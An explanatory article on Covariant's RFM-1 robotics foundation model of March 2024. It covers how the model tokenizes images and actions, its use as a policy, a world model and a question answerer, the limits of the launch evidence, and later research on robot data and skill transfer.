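# RFM-1, Covariant's robotics foundation model of March 2024

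## What Covariant announced and how the model was built

RFM-1 (Robotics Foundation Model 1) is an AI model for robots that the American company Covariant announced on 11 March 2024. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. Covariant trained it on internet data and on records from its own robots, which pick goods out of bins in warehouses. The model treats words, pictures, robot movements and sensor readings as one kind of data, and can take any of them as input and produce any of them as output. Covariant presented it as a first step in expanding from warehouse arms to robots of every kind.

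### The company and its robots

Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the company in 2017 with three of his former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Abbeel, Chen and Duan had worked together at OpenAI. The founders first called the company Embodied Intelligence. According to MIT Technology Review's *These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots* (2017), they planned to have manufacturing robots learn from human workers through virtual reality. The company instead built its business in warehouses.

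A picking robot takes items from a bin of mixed goods and puts them in a box or on a conveyor. Software uses a camera to choose an item and a spot to grip, and the arm lifts the item with a suction gripper. This is difficult because the items need different handling, as a shampoo bottle and a shirt in a loose plastic bag do, and they lie on top of one another in arrangements that no programmer could specify in advance. The Batch, an AI newsletter, reported in *Packing Robots Get a Grip* that Covariant's system used a single neural network for all objects and could handle around 10,000 different items. The company trained it partly by imitation learning (copying demonstrations) and partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). In WIRED's *AI Helps Warehouse Robots Pick Up New Tricks*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said he found it particularly impressive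 that the system had run in a commercial setting for a prolonged period.

Covariant was an established supplier by the time of the launch. It had raised $222 million and, according to its press release, had customers in 15 countries and hundreds of robots at work. Those robots brought in revenue and also produced records of what they did, which Covariant used to build RFM-1.

### One sequence for every kind of data

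A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. In *Foundation models and the future of robotics*, Chen gave the usual reason for building one, which is that training on more tasks improves performance on each of them because what the model learns on one task carries over to others. The survey *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (2023) uses the name "robotics foundation model" only for models trained on robot data to solve robot tasks, which excludes an ordinary chatbot connected to a robot arm.

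According to *Conversational Robots*, The Batch's report on the launch, Covariant started with a large language model pretrained on text and trained it further on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. Google DeepMind had similarly built RT-2, its 2023 robot-control model, on a pretrained vision-and-language model.

A language model works on tokens, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word, each with a number. Any other kind of data has to be converted into tokens as well. TLDR's *Covariant Announces a Universal AI Platform for Robots* (2024) lists images, video, joint angles, force readings and suction strength. Covariant did not publish its conversion method, and The Batch's report mentions only that proprietary models did the converting.

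A method has been published for an earlier model of the same type, DeepMind's Gato. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) fully describes Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its text tokens are numbered from 0 to 31,999. The team cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They compressed continuous quantities, such as joint angles, into the range from −1 to 1, sorted them into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upward. A joint angle that comes out at 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768, which the network processes as another entry in the sequence, just like a text token.

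Once everything is a token, training consists of next-token prediction: the model has to predict each token of a sequence from the ones before it. In symbols,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

The left side is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. The right side is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. For example, if the model assigns the first of three tokens a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training adjusts the parameters so that sequences that actually occurred get higher probabilities.

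The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence and isn't specific to robots. Covariant's bet is that one network can learn all of the factors well, including those where the next token is part of a motor command or video frame.

### One bin, three uses

MIT Technology Review's launch article, *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn*, describes a bin of sports equipment that contains a pack of tennis balls. Covariant did not publish the order in which it arranged its training data, but the record of one pick from this bin might follow the order of events: a photograph of the bin, the instruction, the robot's action, and video of the result. In training, the model would then have to predict the action from the photograph and the instruction, and the video from the photograph and the action. One record would therefore train the model on two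 tasks. Records that pair a picture with a question and its answer train it on a third task, answering questions about pictures.

After training, the use depends only on which tokens the operator puts in and which kind the operator wants out:

| Input | Output | The model serves as |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bin, and "pick up the pack of tennis balls" | Robot action | Policy |
| Photograph of the bin, and a particular grasp | Video of the bin during and after the grasp | World model |
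| Photograph of the bin, and "are there any tennis balls here?" | Text | Question answerer |

A policy is the part of a robot system that turns observations into actions. Control is language-conditioned when a written or spoken instruction helps determine the action, as in the first row. A model built only for that row, which takes images and an instruction and outputs actions, is called a vision-language-action model. A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present scene and an action. Covariant called RFM-1 an "any-to-any" model because it was meant to do all of this. FavTutor, closely paraphrasing Covariant's launch post, also mentions marking out the separate objects in an image and predicting the sensor readings that a planned grasp would produce.

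Gato could not have done what the second row describes. Reed and colleagues excluded image tokens from the training loss, so the network took images as input but did not learn to generate them. They left that as a possible direction for future work. This is the clearest design difference between the two models. RFM-1 was also nearly seven times larger, with 8 billion parameters to Gato's 1.2 billion. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it would run fast enough to control a real robot.

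A policy trained by next-token prediction learns to imitate what the robot did, including mistakes such as dropping items, unless someone removes or labels the failed attempts. To avoid this, Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that scored at least 80% of what an expert system achieved on the task. Covariant's records included the outcome of each attempt, so it could have done something similar, but its launch materials do not describe how training used those outcomes.

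The same design also allows in-context learning, in which the model improves from examples in its input without changes to its parameters. Every prediction depends on all the earlier tokens, so an operator can put a record of previous attempts before the new task, and the predicted action will shift in response. Gato's testers did this by starting each control task with part of a successful demonstration. Covariant claimed in its press release that robots with RFM-1 could learn from their own attempts in minutes rather than weeks or months.

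### The training data

Chen said Covariant had to gather its own data because there is "no internet to scrape" for robots' interactions with physical objects. The company had collected tens of millions of trajectories from robots at dozens of customers. Each trajectory records the observations, actions and result of one robot attempt. According to FavTutor's paraphrase, the data included still images, video from several angles, descriptions of the station and the task, readings from pressure sensors and motor encoders (which report a joint's position), and measures of the outcome. Customers had consented to the collection, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Covariant is building ChatGPT for robots*.

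Covariant also claimed an advantage in the kind of data it had. Sohn, Nagabandi and colleagues wrote in the company's launch post, *Giving Robots Human-like Reasoning Capabilities*, that most existing robot datasets show slow-moving robots in lab-like settings, handling objects that hardly move. A warehouse arm has to work quickly, and objects behave differently when they are moved at speed.

The figure of "tens of millions" is easily believable. According to Sohn and colleagues, Covariant's working robots often complete 1,000 successful cycles an hour. At that rate, a hundred robots running ten hours a day would make a million picks daily, and Covariant had been collecting data since 2018. If anything, the number looks low, which suggests that the company kept or counted only part of what its robots recorded. For comparison, Gato's training included 15,700 episodes from a real robot arm,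 and nearly all of its other control data came from simulators and games.

In its launch materials, Covariant did not disclose RFM-1's underlying language model, the proportions of internet and robot data, or the computing power used for training. Shortly before the launch, Chen wrote that the company's model at the time also learned from simulated data, but it is unclear whether RFM-1 did. Most seriously, Covariant published no technical paper or benchmark table, so there is no success rate for RFM-1 on any set of tasks and no comparison with another model, or even with the software already running on Covariant's robots. The figure of 1,000 cycles an hour and the accompanying claim of over 99% precision describe the existing fleet. By contrast, Reed and colleagues reported that Gato passed half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, and identified the three levels of BabyAI,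 a simulated test of following instructions, on which it scored below 80%.

No paper on RFM-1 seems to have followed, either. *VAT*, a December 2025 paper on robot control, still cites Covariant's blog post as its source on the model. The 2026 review *Foundation Models in Robotics* cites the same post, by Sohn and colleagues.

### Whether customers had it

Accounts of the launch disagree on whether customers could use the model yet. In its press release, Covariant said it had "released" RFM-1 that day. The Batch reported that the model was available to Covariant's customers, but MIT Technology Review and SiliconANGLE's *Covariant develops video-generating AI model for powering warehouse robots* (2024) reported that customers would get it in the coming months. The first limitation Krohn (2024) listed a month later, in *RFM-1 Gives Robots Human-like Reasoning and Conversation Abilities*, was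 that Covariant had not yet deployed the model to customers, despite promising offline results.

Krohn also wrongly describes RFM-1 as a robot arm, but on this point FavTutor's separate paraphrase of the launch post and the two news reports support his account. The press release says "released", but it offers the public a live demonstration, by appointment at Covariant's headquarters in Emeryville, California, or at a trade fair in Atlanta that week, so the word is best read as "unveiled". The Batch is the only source that conflicts with this account, and it was probably wrong. In March 2024, Covariant had tested RFM-1 on recorded data and shown it to visitors on a real robot, but no customer's warehouse depended on it.

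The confusion persists in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, which describes RFM-1 as deployed in high-throughput production cells but cites, for the model, 2024 work by Sohn and colleagues that predates any deployment. Covariant's own terminology may have contributed, because in early 2024 Chen was already using "robotics foundation model" for the company's previous model, which was running in warehouses.

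Headlines at the time described ambitions well beyond the warehouse. TechCrunch described Covariant as "building ChatGPT for robots" and quoted Chen as saying that RFM-1 "is basically a large language model (LLM), but for robot language". The New York Times headlined its report "How the A.I. That Drives ChatGPT Will Move Into the Physical World". The comparison is fair about the mechanism, since both systems work by next-token prediction, but misleading about RFM-1's status at the time. Anyone could open ChatGPT and find its mistakes, while RFM-1 was open only to people with an appointment or a trade-fair pass. *On Covariant* (2024), a personal blog, put the question "Hype or real?" above excerpts from the launch post, which it copied out the same day.

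Evan Ackerman's article in IEEE Spectrum had "universal AI platform" in its headline, but the text was more careful. According to the excerpt in the company profile *Covariant*, Abbeel told Ackerman that the long-term vision was "any task, any embodiment", where an embodiment is the body a model controls, such as an arm with a suction gripper or a humanoid. Ackerman added that RFM-1 was focused entirely on warehouse manipulation for the moment, because Covariant had trained it on that.

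## Predicting outcomes as video and following instructions in English

Covariant's two main claims were that RFM-1 could predict the result of a grasp as video, which would let a picking robot compare grasps before moving, and that warehouse staff could tell the robot what to do in ordinary English. Covariant supported both claims with demonstrations but gave no measurements for either.

### Choosing a grasp by predicting its result

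Planning with a world model takes four steps. To pick the pack of tennis balls from the bin of sports equipment, the software first proposes several grasps, say at three different spots on the pack. For each grasp, the world model generates a video of what would happen to the bin. Another piece of software, or the same model, then scores each video on whether the pack comes out cleanly, drags something else along or falls. Finally, the robot carries out the grasp with the best score.

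Since the model works with probabilities, it can generate several different videos for the same grasp, and their average score estimates how good the grasp is. With K videos per grasp, the rule is

best grasp = argmaxₐ (1/K) Σₖ s(vₖ), with each video vₖ drawn from p(v | o, a).

Here o is the photograph of the bin, a is a grasp, and s is the score, which might be 1 if the pack comes out and 0 if it doesn't. If the pack comes out in 9 of 10 videos for the first spot, 6 of 10 for the second and 4 of 10 for the third, the average scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot grasps the pack at the first spot.

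Covariant described this use in its press release, saying that robots "simulate the result of future scenarios and select the best course of action". SiliconANGLE described a slightly different procedure, in which the robot generates a video of the task done properly and works out what to do from the video. Researchers have tried both procedures, but the one in the press release fits the four steps better.

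Hand-built simulators, the usual way to predict physical outcomes, require the weight, shape and friction of every object. A warehouse robot doesn't have this data for a bag it hasn't encountered before. Sohn and colleagues argued that a learned model can make predictions without it, can run fast enough for live use, and gets more accurate as training data accumulates.

A reasonable objection to predicting outcomes as video is that most of what a video contains doesn't matter. Google DeepMind (2020) made this point about MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model but predicts only what bears on its decisions, such as how good a position is. Knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than predicting the pattern of the raindrops. *Back to the Features* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's Cosmos video models took 22 million GPU-hours, and that some of their capacity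 may go to irrelevant detail. In picking, success depends on the seal between suction cup and plastic, which is hard for a camera to see, and not on the exact look of a crumpled label. RFM-1 could partly address this problem because it could predict sensor readings as well as pictures.

### What Covariant's videos established

Covariant's statement combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that the videos look realistic, that they are physically accurate, and that a robot using them picks items better.

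Covariant's launch post included video clips generated by RFM-1, and FavTutor describes an example in which the model correctly predicted how a bin would look a few seconds after a given grasp.

Physical accuracy is harder to establish, and a few chosen examples are not enough. Suppose 97 of every 100 grasps in the training records succeeded. A model that always shows a successful pick would be right 97% of the time, and its videos might look perfect, but it would be useless for planning because it would give every grasp the same score. The proper test is to keep the scene fixed, change the grasp, include some bad grasps, and count how often the predicted result matches the real one. Covariant released no such count for RFM-1. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, later published a demonstration of part of this test, in which its world model generated four different futures from one starting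 scene, each for a different sequence of actions.

There was no evidence that the world model improved picking. Covariant wrote that it "improves speed and reliability", but no customer's robot was using it at the time. To support that claim, the company would have had to run the same robots on the same goods with and without the model's predictions and report the difference.

In the press release, Abbeel credited recent generative AI with "beautiful video creation capabilities" but called the models "very disconnected from physical reality". The obvious comparison was Sora, the text-to-video model that OpenAI had shown the month before. His criticism was fair as far as the models' inputs were concerned. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, list Sora among the models that often don't take robot actions as input, and without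 such input a model can't compare two grasps. But Abbeel's contrast also implies that RFM-1 got the physics right where other models got it wrong, and Covariant offered no side-by-side test of that.

### The limit of 512 pixels and 5 frames a second

Covariant admitted that RFM-1's videos were limited to about 512 by 512 pixels and about 5 frames a second. According to FavTutor's paraphrase, the cause was the model's context length, the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The model could already capture how large objects deform, but it handled small objects and fast motion poorly.

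Context length limits how many seconds of video the model can process at once. Covariant gave neither the number of tokens per frame nor the context length, so this example assumes 1,024 tokens per frame, in a grid of 32 by 32, and a context of 8,192 tokens. At five frames a second, one second of video takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 tokens, and the whole context holds 8,192 ÷ 5,120 = 1.6 seconds, or eight frames. That is less than half of the 3.6 seconds that a single pick takes at 1,000 picks an hour. Doubling the frame rate would cut the 1.6 seconds to 0.8. Doubling the resolution in both directions instead would quadruple the tokens per frame and cut the 1.6 seconds to 0.4.

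Five frames a second is slow for a fast arm. An object moving at 1 metre a second travels 20 centimetres between frames. An item that slips off the suction cup also falls about 20 centimetres in its first fifth of a second, so the start of a drop, the most important event to predict when planning, can happen entirely between two frames.

If a bin 60 centimetres wide fills the picture, each pixel covers 1.2 millimetres, so the resolution is less of a problem than it might seem. Under the same assumptions, however, each token has to represent a patch nearly 2 centimetres wide, and Sohn and colleagues wrote that an error of a fraction of a centimetre can halt operations.

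Planning multiplies the number of tokens needed. Ten one-second videos for each of three grasps come to 153,600 tokens, and generating them within a 3.6-second cycle would take more than 42,000 tokens a second. This is possible, since hardware can generate many videos in parallel and the robot can plan one pick while finishing another, but it is a lot of computing for one arm. RFM-1 could also skip the motion and predict a single picture of the bin after the grasp in place of each video, which brings the total down to 30,720 tokens. FavTutor distinguishes a "low-level" world model, which predicts every fraction of a second, from a "high-level" one, which jumps a few seconds ahead. The high-level model is probably more practical for choosing a grasp, though it doesn't show how the item got from one place to the other.

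Later video models save tokens by compressing several frames together. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports that one of them, Wan 2.2-5B, compresses video 4-fold in time and 16-fold in each spatial dimension. At 512 by 512 pixels, every four frames become one 32 by 32 grid. At RFM-1's frame rate, 8,192 grid positions would then cover about 6.4 seconds of video instead of 1.6.

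### Instructions in English

The language demonstrations were simple but convincing within their limits. *Conversational Robots*, in The Batch, describes one in which an operator shows RFM-1 a bin of fruit and asks whether it contains any. The model can answer yes and then take further questions about the kind and colour. Asked to "pick all the red apples", it generates the commands to remove them from the bin. MIT Technology Review reported that the robot could pick up the pack of tennis balls, generate an image of the bin without it, or produce a bird's-eye video of itself doing the job.

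One demonstration showed that when RFM-1 predicted it couldn't hold an item properly, it could tell the operator and ask for suggestions. In The Batch's example, the operator told the robot to move 2 centimetres from the top of the object and knock it over gently. The robot did this and then found a new grip by itself. In MIT Technology Review's example, the operator could suggest using eight suction cups instead of six. According to Sohn and colleagues, the robot could also suggest why it was having trouble and apply the operator's advice to later picks.

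This would be useful in a warehouse, where a stuck robot otherwise waits for someone to clear the bin or for an engineer to change the code. But it depends on the model detecting when it is about to fail, and Covariant didn't report how often the model requested help needlessly or failed without requesting it. The model's explanations also need checking, because it produces them by next-token prediction, like any other text, and a plausible reason for a bad grip may not be the real one.

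Lerrel Pinto runs a robotics lab at New York University and has no ties to Covariant. He told MIT Technology Review that researchers had built basic multimodal robots in labs before, but that deploying one at scale that could communicate in so many modes was an impressive feat. He was praising an upcoming deployment, as the model had not yet reached customers.

During the demonstration, Chen invited the magazine's reporter to type anything he liked. The reporter asked the robot to "return the banana to Tote Two" (a tote is a plastic storage bin). The robot took out a sponge, then an apple and many other things, before it dealt with the banana. Chen explained that the model "doesn't understand the new concept" and that it might not work well yet where it lacked good training data.

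That explanation is plausible. Goods in a warehouse mostly move one way, from storage to customer, so Covariant's robots would rarely have had to put an item back. To follow an instruction to "return" something, the model also has to connect it with an earlier move. But the explanation doesn't account for the sponge. A model that can tell a red apple from other fruit should be able to tell a sponge from a banana, however it interprets the verb. One unfamiliar word seems to have disrupted the model's handling of a part of the instruction that it should have been able to follow. The eventual success is weak evidence that the model understood the instruction, since a robot that keeps taking items out of a bin at random will reach the banana sooner or later.

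The report of the test doesn't mention the robot asking for help either, although Covariant said it could in this kind of situation. One prompt isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but this was the only instruction in the published accounts of the launch that an outsider chose, and the robot handled it badly.

Covariant acknowledged that RFM-1 was more limited than its headline suggested. The model was beginning to follow basic commands that changed its behaviour locally, but programmers still wrote most of the "orchestration logic" in Python and C++. This code puts the steps of a job in order and determines, for example, which bin comes next, how many items go in each box, and what happens when a box is full. An operator could use English to say which item to pick or how to grip it, but only within a program written by an engineer. MIT Technology Review imagined a manager telling robots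 to pack 600 meal kits from a recipe and take no breaks. That order is nearly all orchestration, so RFM-1 could not have carried it out from the English alone. Krohn reports that Covariant hoped people would eventually write whole robot programs in ordinary language.

### The "human-like ability to reason"

The titles of Covariant's press release and launch post both refer to human-like reasoning. The press release links this to abilities that resemble parts of human reasoning: imagining the result of an action before taking it, talking a problem over with someone, and learning from one's mistakes.

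RFM-1 could generate predictions, and it could ask for advice and use it. If "reasoning" means only having some version of these abilities, it arguably qualified. "Human-like" reasoning implies much more, because people can use these abilities in situations they haven't met before. A new warehouse worker who has never returned a banana to a tote can do it at the first attempt. RFM-1 did well on requests close to its training data and badly on one slightly outside it, as one would expect from a model that had learned the patterns of warehouse picking. The term "human-like" was marketing that the evidence from the launch doesn't support.

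### Learning from attempts without retraining

The last item on Covariant's list was in-context learning, which the company called "learning from self-reflection" in its press release. For example, if a robot has failed twice to lift a slippery bag by its middle, the record of both attempts in the model's input should make it more likely to try a corner next time. This effect lasts only while the record stays in the input.

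Records of past attempts take up the same context as video. On the earlier assumptions, an attempt with one photograph before and one after takes 2,048 tokens. Three attempts and a photograph of the present scene take 7,168 of the 8,192 tokens, which leaves 1,024 for all the actions, sensor readings and instructions. With that much context, a robot could learn from its last few attempts but not from a whole morning's work.

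Covariant returned to the subject in 2024 with an update on using in-context learning to improve grasping. The video listing *rfm-1* includes a 37-second clip about it. A clip that short can show a robot succeeding after a failure, but robots often succeed on a second attempt anyway. Testing whether the robot learned from the failure would require comparing success rates on unfamiliar items with and without the earlier attempts in the input.

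Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues later found, in *RICL*, that vision-language-action models trained by imitation don't naturally learn in context, and they retrained one to do so. One likely reason is that a model can learn to imitate clean, separate demonstrations without using earlier attempts. Covariant's records may have been better suited to teaching in-context learning, since a warehouse robot that drops an item often tries again, and the failure and the retry are recorded one after the other.

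Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the company's robot model succeeded 59% of the time on short new tasks after seeing 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration, with no change to its parameters. Ten small parameter updates, using five minutes of data per task, raised that to 83%. Generalist AI calls GEN-1.5 the first model it knows of with this general ability. This is compatible with Covariant's earlier claim, which was only that RFM-1 could improve its grasping within a familiar job. But because GEN-1.5 succeeded only 59% of the time on tasks that Generalist AI describes as simple, RFM-1 probably could not have learned new skills reliably in this way two years earlier.

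### Abbeel's forecast and later world models

Covariant's researchers also hoped to train the robot on videos that the model had generated. "Training on that will be a reality," Abbeel told MIT Technology Review in March 2024, and he predicted that it would be the topic of conversation within half a year. The magazine's reporter worried that the model's errors would compound.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in March 2026. They trained a video model on recordings of a two-armed robot doing six real tasks, including grasping a mug, routing a rope, packing a box and sweeping up a pile. A person steered the simulated robot with a keyboard or a simple controller, and the model generated what the camera would have seen. The team trained four kinds of policy on these generated recordings and compared them with policies trained on the same amount of real data. The policies performed about equally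 well at every mixture, from all real to all generated. Success in the simulator also correlated strongly with success on the real robot, so developers can use the simulator to compare policies without running thousands of physical trials.

The simulator runs on a single consumer graphics card for more than 10 minutes, or over 9,000 frames, at 15 frames a second, three times RFM-1's frame rate. To keep the computation per frame steady, the model compresses each image, predicts the next one in compressed form and drops the oldest frames from its context. The team also addressed part of the reporter's worry. A model that predicts from its own output builds on its own mistakes, so they added a little noise to the earlier frames during training, which taught the model to tolerate imperfect input.

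Abbeel was therefore right about the direction, but this result came 18 months after his deadline and falls short of the self-teaching robot his forecast suggests. A person chose every movement in the generated recordings, and the model generated only the consequences. Collecting data this way is cheaper because it requires no robot, but it still takes human time. Having a person choose the movements also avoids the worse form of compounding error, in which a model learns its behaviour from its own unsupervised attempts and reinforces its mistakes.

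Work on live planning has also continued. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, a paper of June 2026, reports a world model that improves planning while the robot is at work, as well as the evaluation and training of policies. Its criteria are fidelity (predictions that correlate with reality), consistency and efficiency together, a stricter standard than the good-looking clips expected in 2024. The "world action models" that NVIDIA describes often begin with a large pretrained video generator, which developers adapt to output robot actions, whereas Covariant began with a language model and added video to it.

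NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* presents PsiBorg, the closest relative of RFM-1's design. Like RFM-1, PsiBorg is an any-to-any model that predicts the next token across images and actions, and it adds depth, the motion of each point in the image, and the position of the camera. The same network serves as a policy, a simulator and a progress tracker. Given the current view and a picture of the goal, it predicts how far away the goal is in time, then uses that estimate to choose its next actions. The lab found that this works much better than using the goal picture alone. It has released videos of all three uses without success rates, and lists the paper, code and model as coming soon.

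## Whether data from working robots can produce general-purpose robots

Covariant trained RFM-1 on warehouse picking but presented it as a step toward robots that could do any job. The argument that connects the two has four premises:

1. No internet of robot actions exists, so somebody has to collect the data.
2. Robots that customers pay for collect it in large amounts and at production speed.
3. What a model learns from picking carries over to other tasks and other robot bodies.
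4. More data and larger models then bring the reliability that industry needs.

Results since 2024 reasonably support the premises about data scarcity, data collection and scale. The argument for general-purpose robots also depends on the claim that what robots learn from picking carries over to other work, which is much weaker.

### The shortage of robot data

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* attributes the closure to a lack of training data, a problem that Covariant's founders said they had solved. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba gave a broader explanation in a podcast interview reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021). He said the team had expected to get very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but he had come to think that some components were missing. He suggested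 that the work might resume once video models were powerful enough. The closure is good evidence that self-generated data wasn't enough in 2021, but weaker evidence that recordings from real robots would have been.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley and cofounder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, has estimated the shortage of robot training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. The figure is plausible, since reading 250 words a minute without a break for that long would cover about 13 trillion words. The largest dataset from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, held about one year of recordings. He concluded that at current rates a general-purpose robot would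 arrive in 100,000 years.

The gap is real, but the forecast assumes a fixed rate of collection, and that rate soon rose. Three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, with another 10,000 hours arriving each week. At that rate, which adds 59 years of data per calendar year, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years.

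A robot may also not need to close the whole gap, because it can learn some things from the web. Google's 2023 model RT-2 is evidence for this. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes how Google trained a vision-language model to output gripper positions, using more than 130,000 demonstrations that workers gave by steering 13 robots over 17 months. Researchers then put a Coke can near three framed photographs and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she did not appear in the robot data. The model had learned who she was from the internet and how to move a can from the demonstrations. This weakens the first premise a little, because although robots still lack action data, they need it mainly to learn movements.

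### What paid work can supply

Abbeel compared Covariant's approach with that of Tesla, whose cars collect driving data while their owners use them. The approach is attractive mostly because customers pay for the warehouse robots' work, which also produces the recordings. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data, and somebody has to pay the operator.

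Covariant published no figure in hours for its tens of millions of trajectories. Suppose it had 30 million picks, made at the 1,000 an hour that its robots often reached. Then

30,000,000 picks ÷ 1,000 picks per hour = 30,000 robot-hours,

or about three and a half years of continuous work. Slower picking would mean more hours for the same number of picks.

The closest parallel is PRIME-1, a model that Ambi trained on images from its own parcel-sorting machines. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, in *PRIME-1* (2025), list the hours behind several robot datasets, and later developers have published their own totals:

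| Model | Hours of data | Where the data came from | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | 10,000 | Mainly teleoperated robots | Satish and colleagues |
| RFM-1 (2024) | About 30,000, on the assumptions above | Working picking robots | Estimate from Covariant's trajectory count |
| PRIME-1 (2025) | 20,000, out of 200,000 collected | Working parcel robots | Satish and colleagues |
| GEN-0 (2025) | 270,000 | Devices worn by people | Generalist |
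| GEN-1 (2026) | Over 500,000 | Devices worn by people | Generalist's *GEN-1* |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | Over 100,000 | Hand-held devices | Xiaomi |

By this measure, RFM-1 had a large dataset for early 2024, and other companies had larger ones within two years. But robots doing paid work can produce data in similar volumes. Ambi collected its 200,000 hours with just over 80 sorting machines. To match Generalist's 10,000 hours a week, a company would need about 143 robots working ten hours every day, and Covariant had hundreds of robots.

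Covariant's other argument was about speed. Sohn and colleagues considered laboratory recordings too slow for training warehouse robots. Generalist later gave physical reasons for the same view. As an arm speeds up, friction changes and camera images blur, and teleoperators tend to work slowly because they see with a delay and can't feel what the gripper touches. But Generalist's solution was to record people's hands at work, which captures fast movement without a robot.

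Paid robots do collect data quickly, then, but so can other methods. Customers only pay for robots that already work, so a fleet collects data only on tasks that robots can already do, a limit that wearable devices don't have. Goldberg accepts this and proposes to start with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry, until a robot is good enough to sell. The data it records at work is then used to improve it and prepare it for a closely related skill. Ambi went from sorting parcels to stacking them in this way. The method is sensible, but it adds only one closely related task at a time.

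### From picking to other tasks

Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, objected that driving a screw or peeling ginger is not pick-and-place. Lifting items with a suction gripper, even 30 million of them, doesn't involve turning a tool while pressing on it or following an uneven surface with a blade. Covariant replied that RFM-1 had controlled similar hardware that was absent from its training data. That is useful for a company whose customers own different arms, but it doesn't answer Agrawal's objection about new tasks, because Covariant's example was the same kind of task on a similar machine.

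Ambi's results are consistent with the objection. When Satish and colleagues pretrained PRIME-1 on public image datasets instead of Ambi's own warehouse images, its error in judging depth rose by 23%. This suggests that the match between training data and task matters a great deal, which is a good reason to collect data on the job but also a reason to doubt that the data will be as useful elsewhere. Goldberg made no larger claim for the model, and told Brumfiel (2025), in *ChatGPT can help write an essay*, that PRIME-1 would not be able to handle a pile of clothes.

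Skills carry over when the training data are varied. The best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google researchers helped to found after RT-2. *π0* (2024) describes its first model, which learned from eight kinds of robot doing jobs such as folding clothes, routing cables and building boxes. For the next model, π0.5, the company tested how well a mobile robot followed instructions when parts of the training data were removed. On familiar kinds of task, the full model followed 86% of instructions. This fell to 74% without the π0 data from other robots, and to 66% without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes, so the mobile robot had evidently learned something from stationary machines that were built differently.

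π0.7, of April 2026, went further. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, had it fold shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all of its laundry data came from smaller, lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who also knew the task only from other robots, managed 80.6% on their first attempts with the heavy arms. The model didn't simply copy the old movements either. People had tilted the small gripper to pin the cloth against the table, and π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

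It could also peel cucumbers and carrots, which comes close to Agrawal's ginger. But peeling was in its training data, so this shows that one general model can learn the skill, not whether it could learn it from picking. The air fryer is a better test of a new task. The company had no recordings of a robot loading an air fryer, and a search of the data found only two episodes of its own robots closing one, plus some related material in a public dataset. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the job after a few false starts when told simply to load a sweet potato. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

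In one experiment, Ai and colleagues trained two versions of π0.7, one without the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks and one without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Covariant's data covered a huge variety of objects but very little variety of tasks. If the same is true of RFM-1, another 30 million picks would have helped it less with a new task such as peeling ginger than a far smaller set of recordings from kitchens and workshops.

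The variety of robots in the training data may matter less. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* reports that a model pretrained on a single type of robot learned to fold cloth on other types from fewer than 200 demonstrations. The explanation offered is that arms of different shapes behave similarly when their grippers follow the same path. This result somewhat supports Covariant's hopes of reaching "any embodiment". It seems to conflict with the π0.5 result, although removing the other robots' data from π0.5 also removed the tasks and places recorded in that data.

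Lerrel Pinto, the New York University researcher who praised RFM-1's range, predicted in *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* that the winners would be groups with large amounts of robot data or the means to generate it. The means to generate data has turned out to be more important. Physical Intelligence and Generalist chose what to record, so they could pay to collect varied data, whereas a warehouse fleet only records robots handling the items its customers order.

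### From more data to reliability

A success rate of 99% sounds finished, but at 1,000 attempts an hour it leaves

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10 failures an hour,

or one every six minutes. If a worker needs a minute to put each one right, one person can look after six robots. At 99.9% the same person could look after sixty. Much of the commercial value of a picking robot therefore lies in the last percentage point, where a model that is good at many things may still lose to a system built for one.

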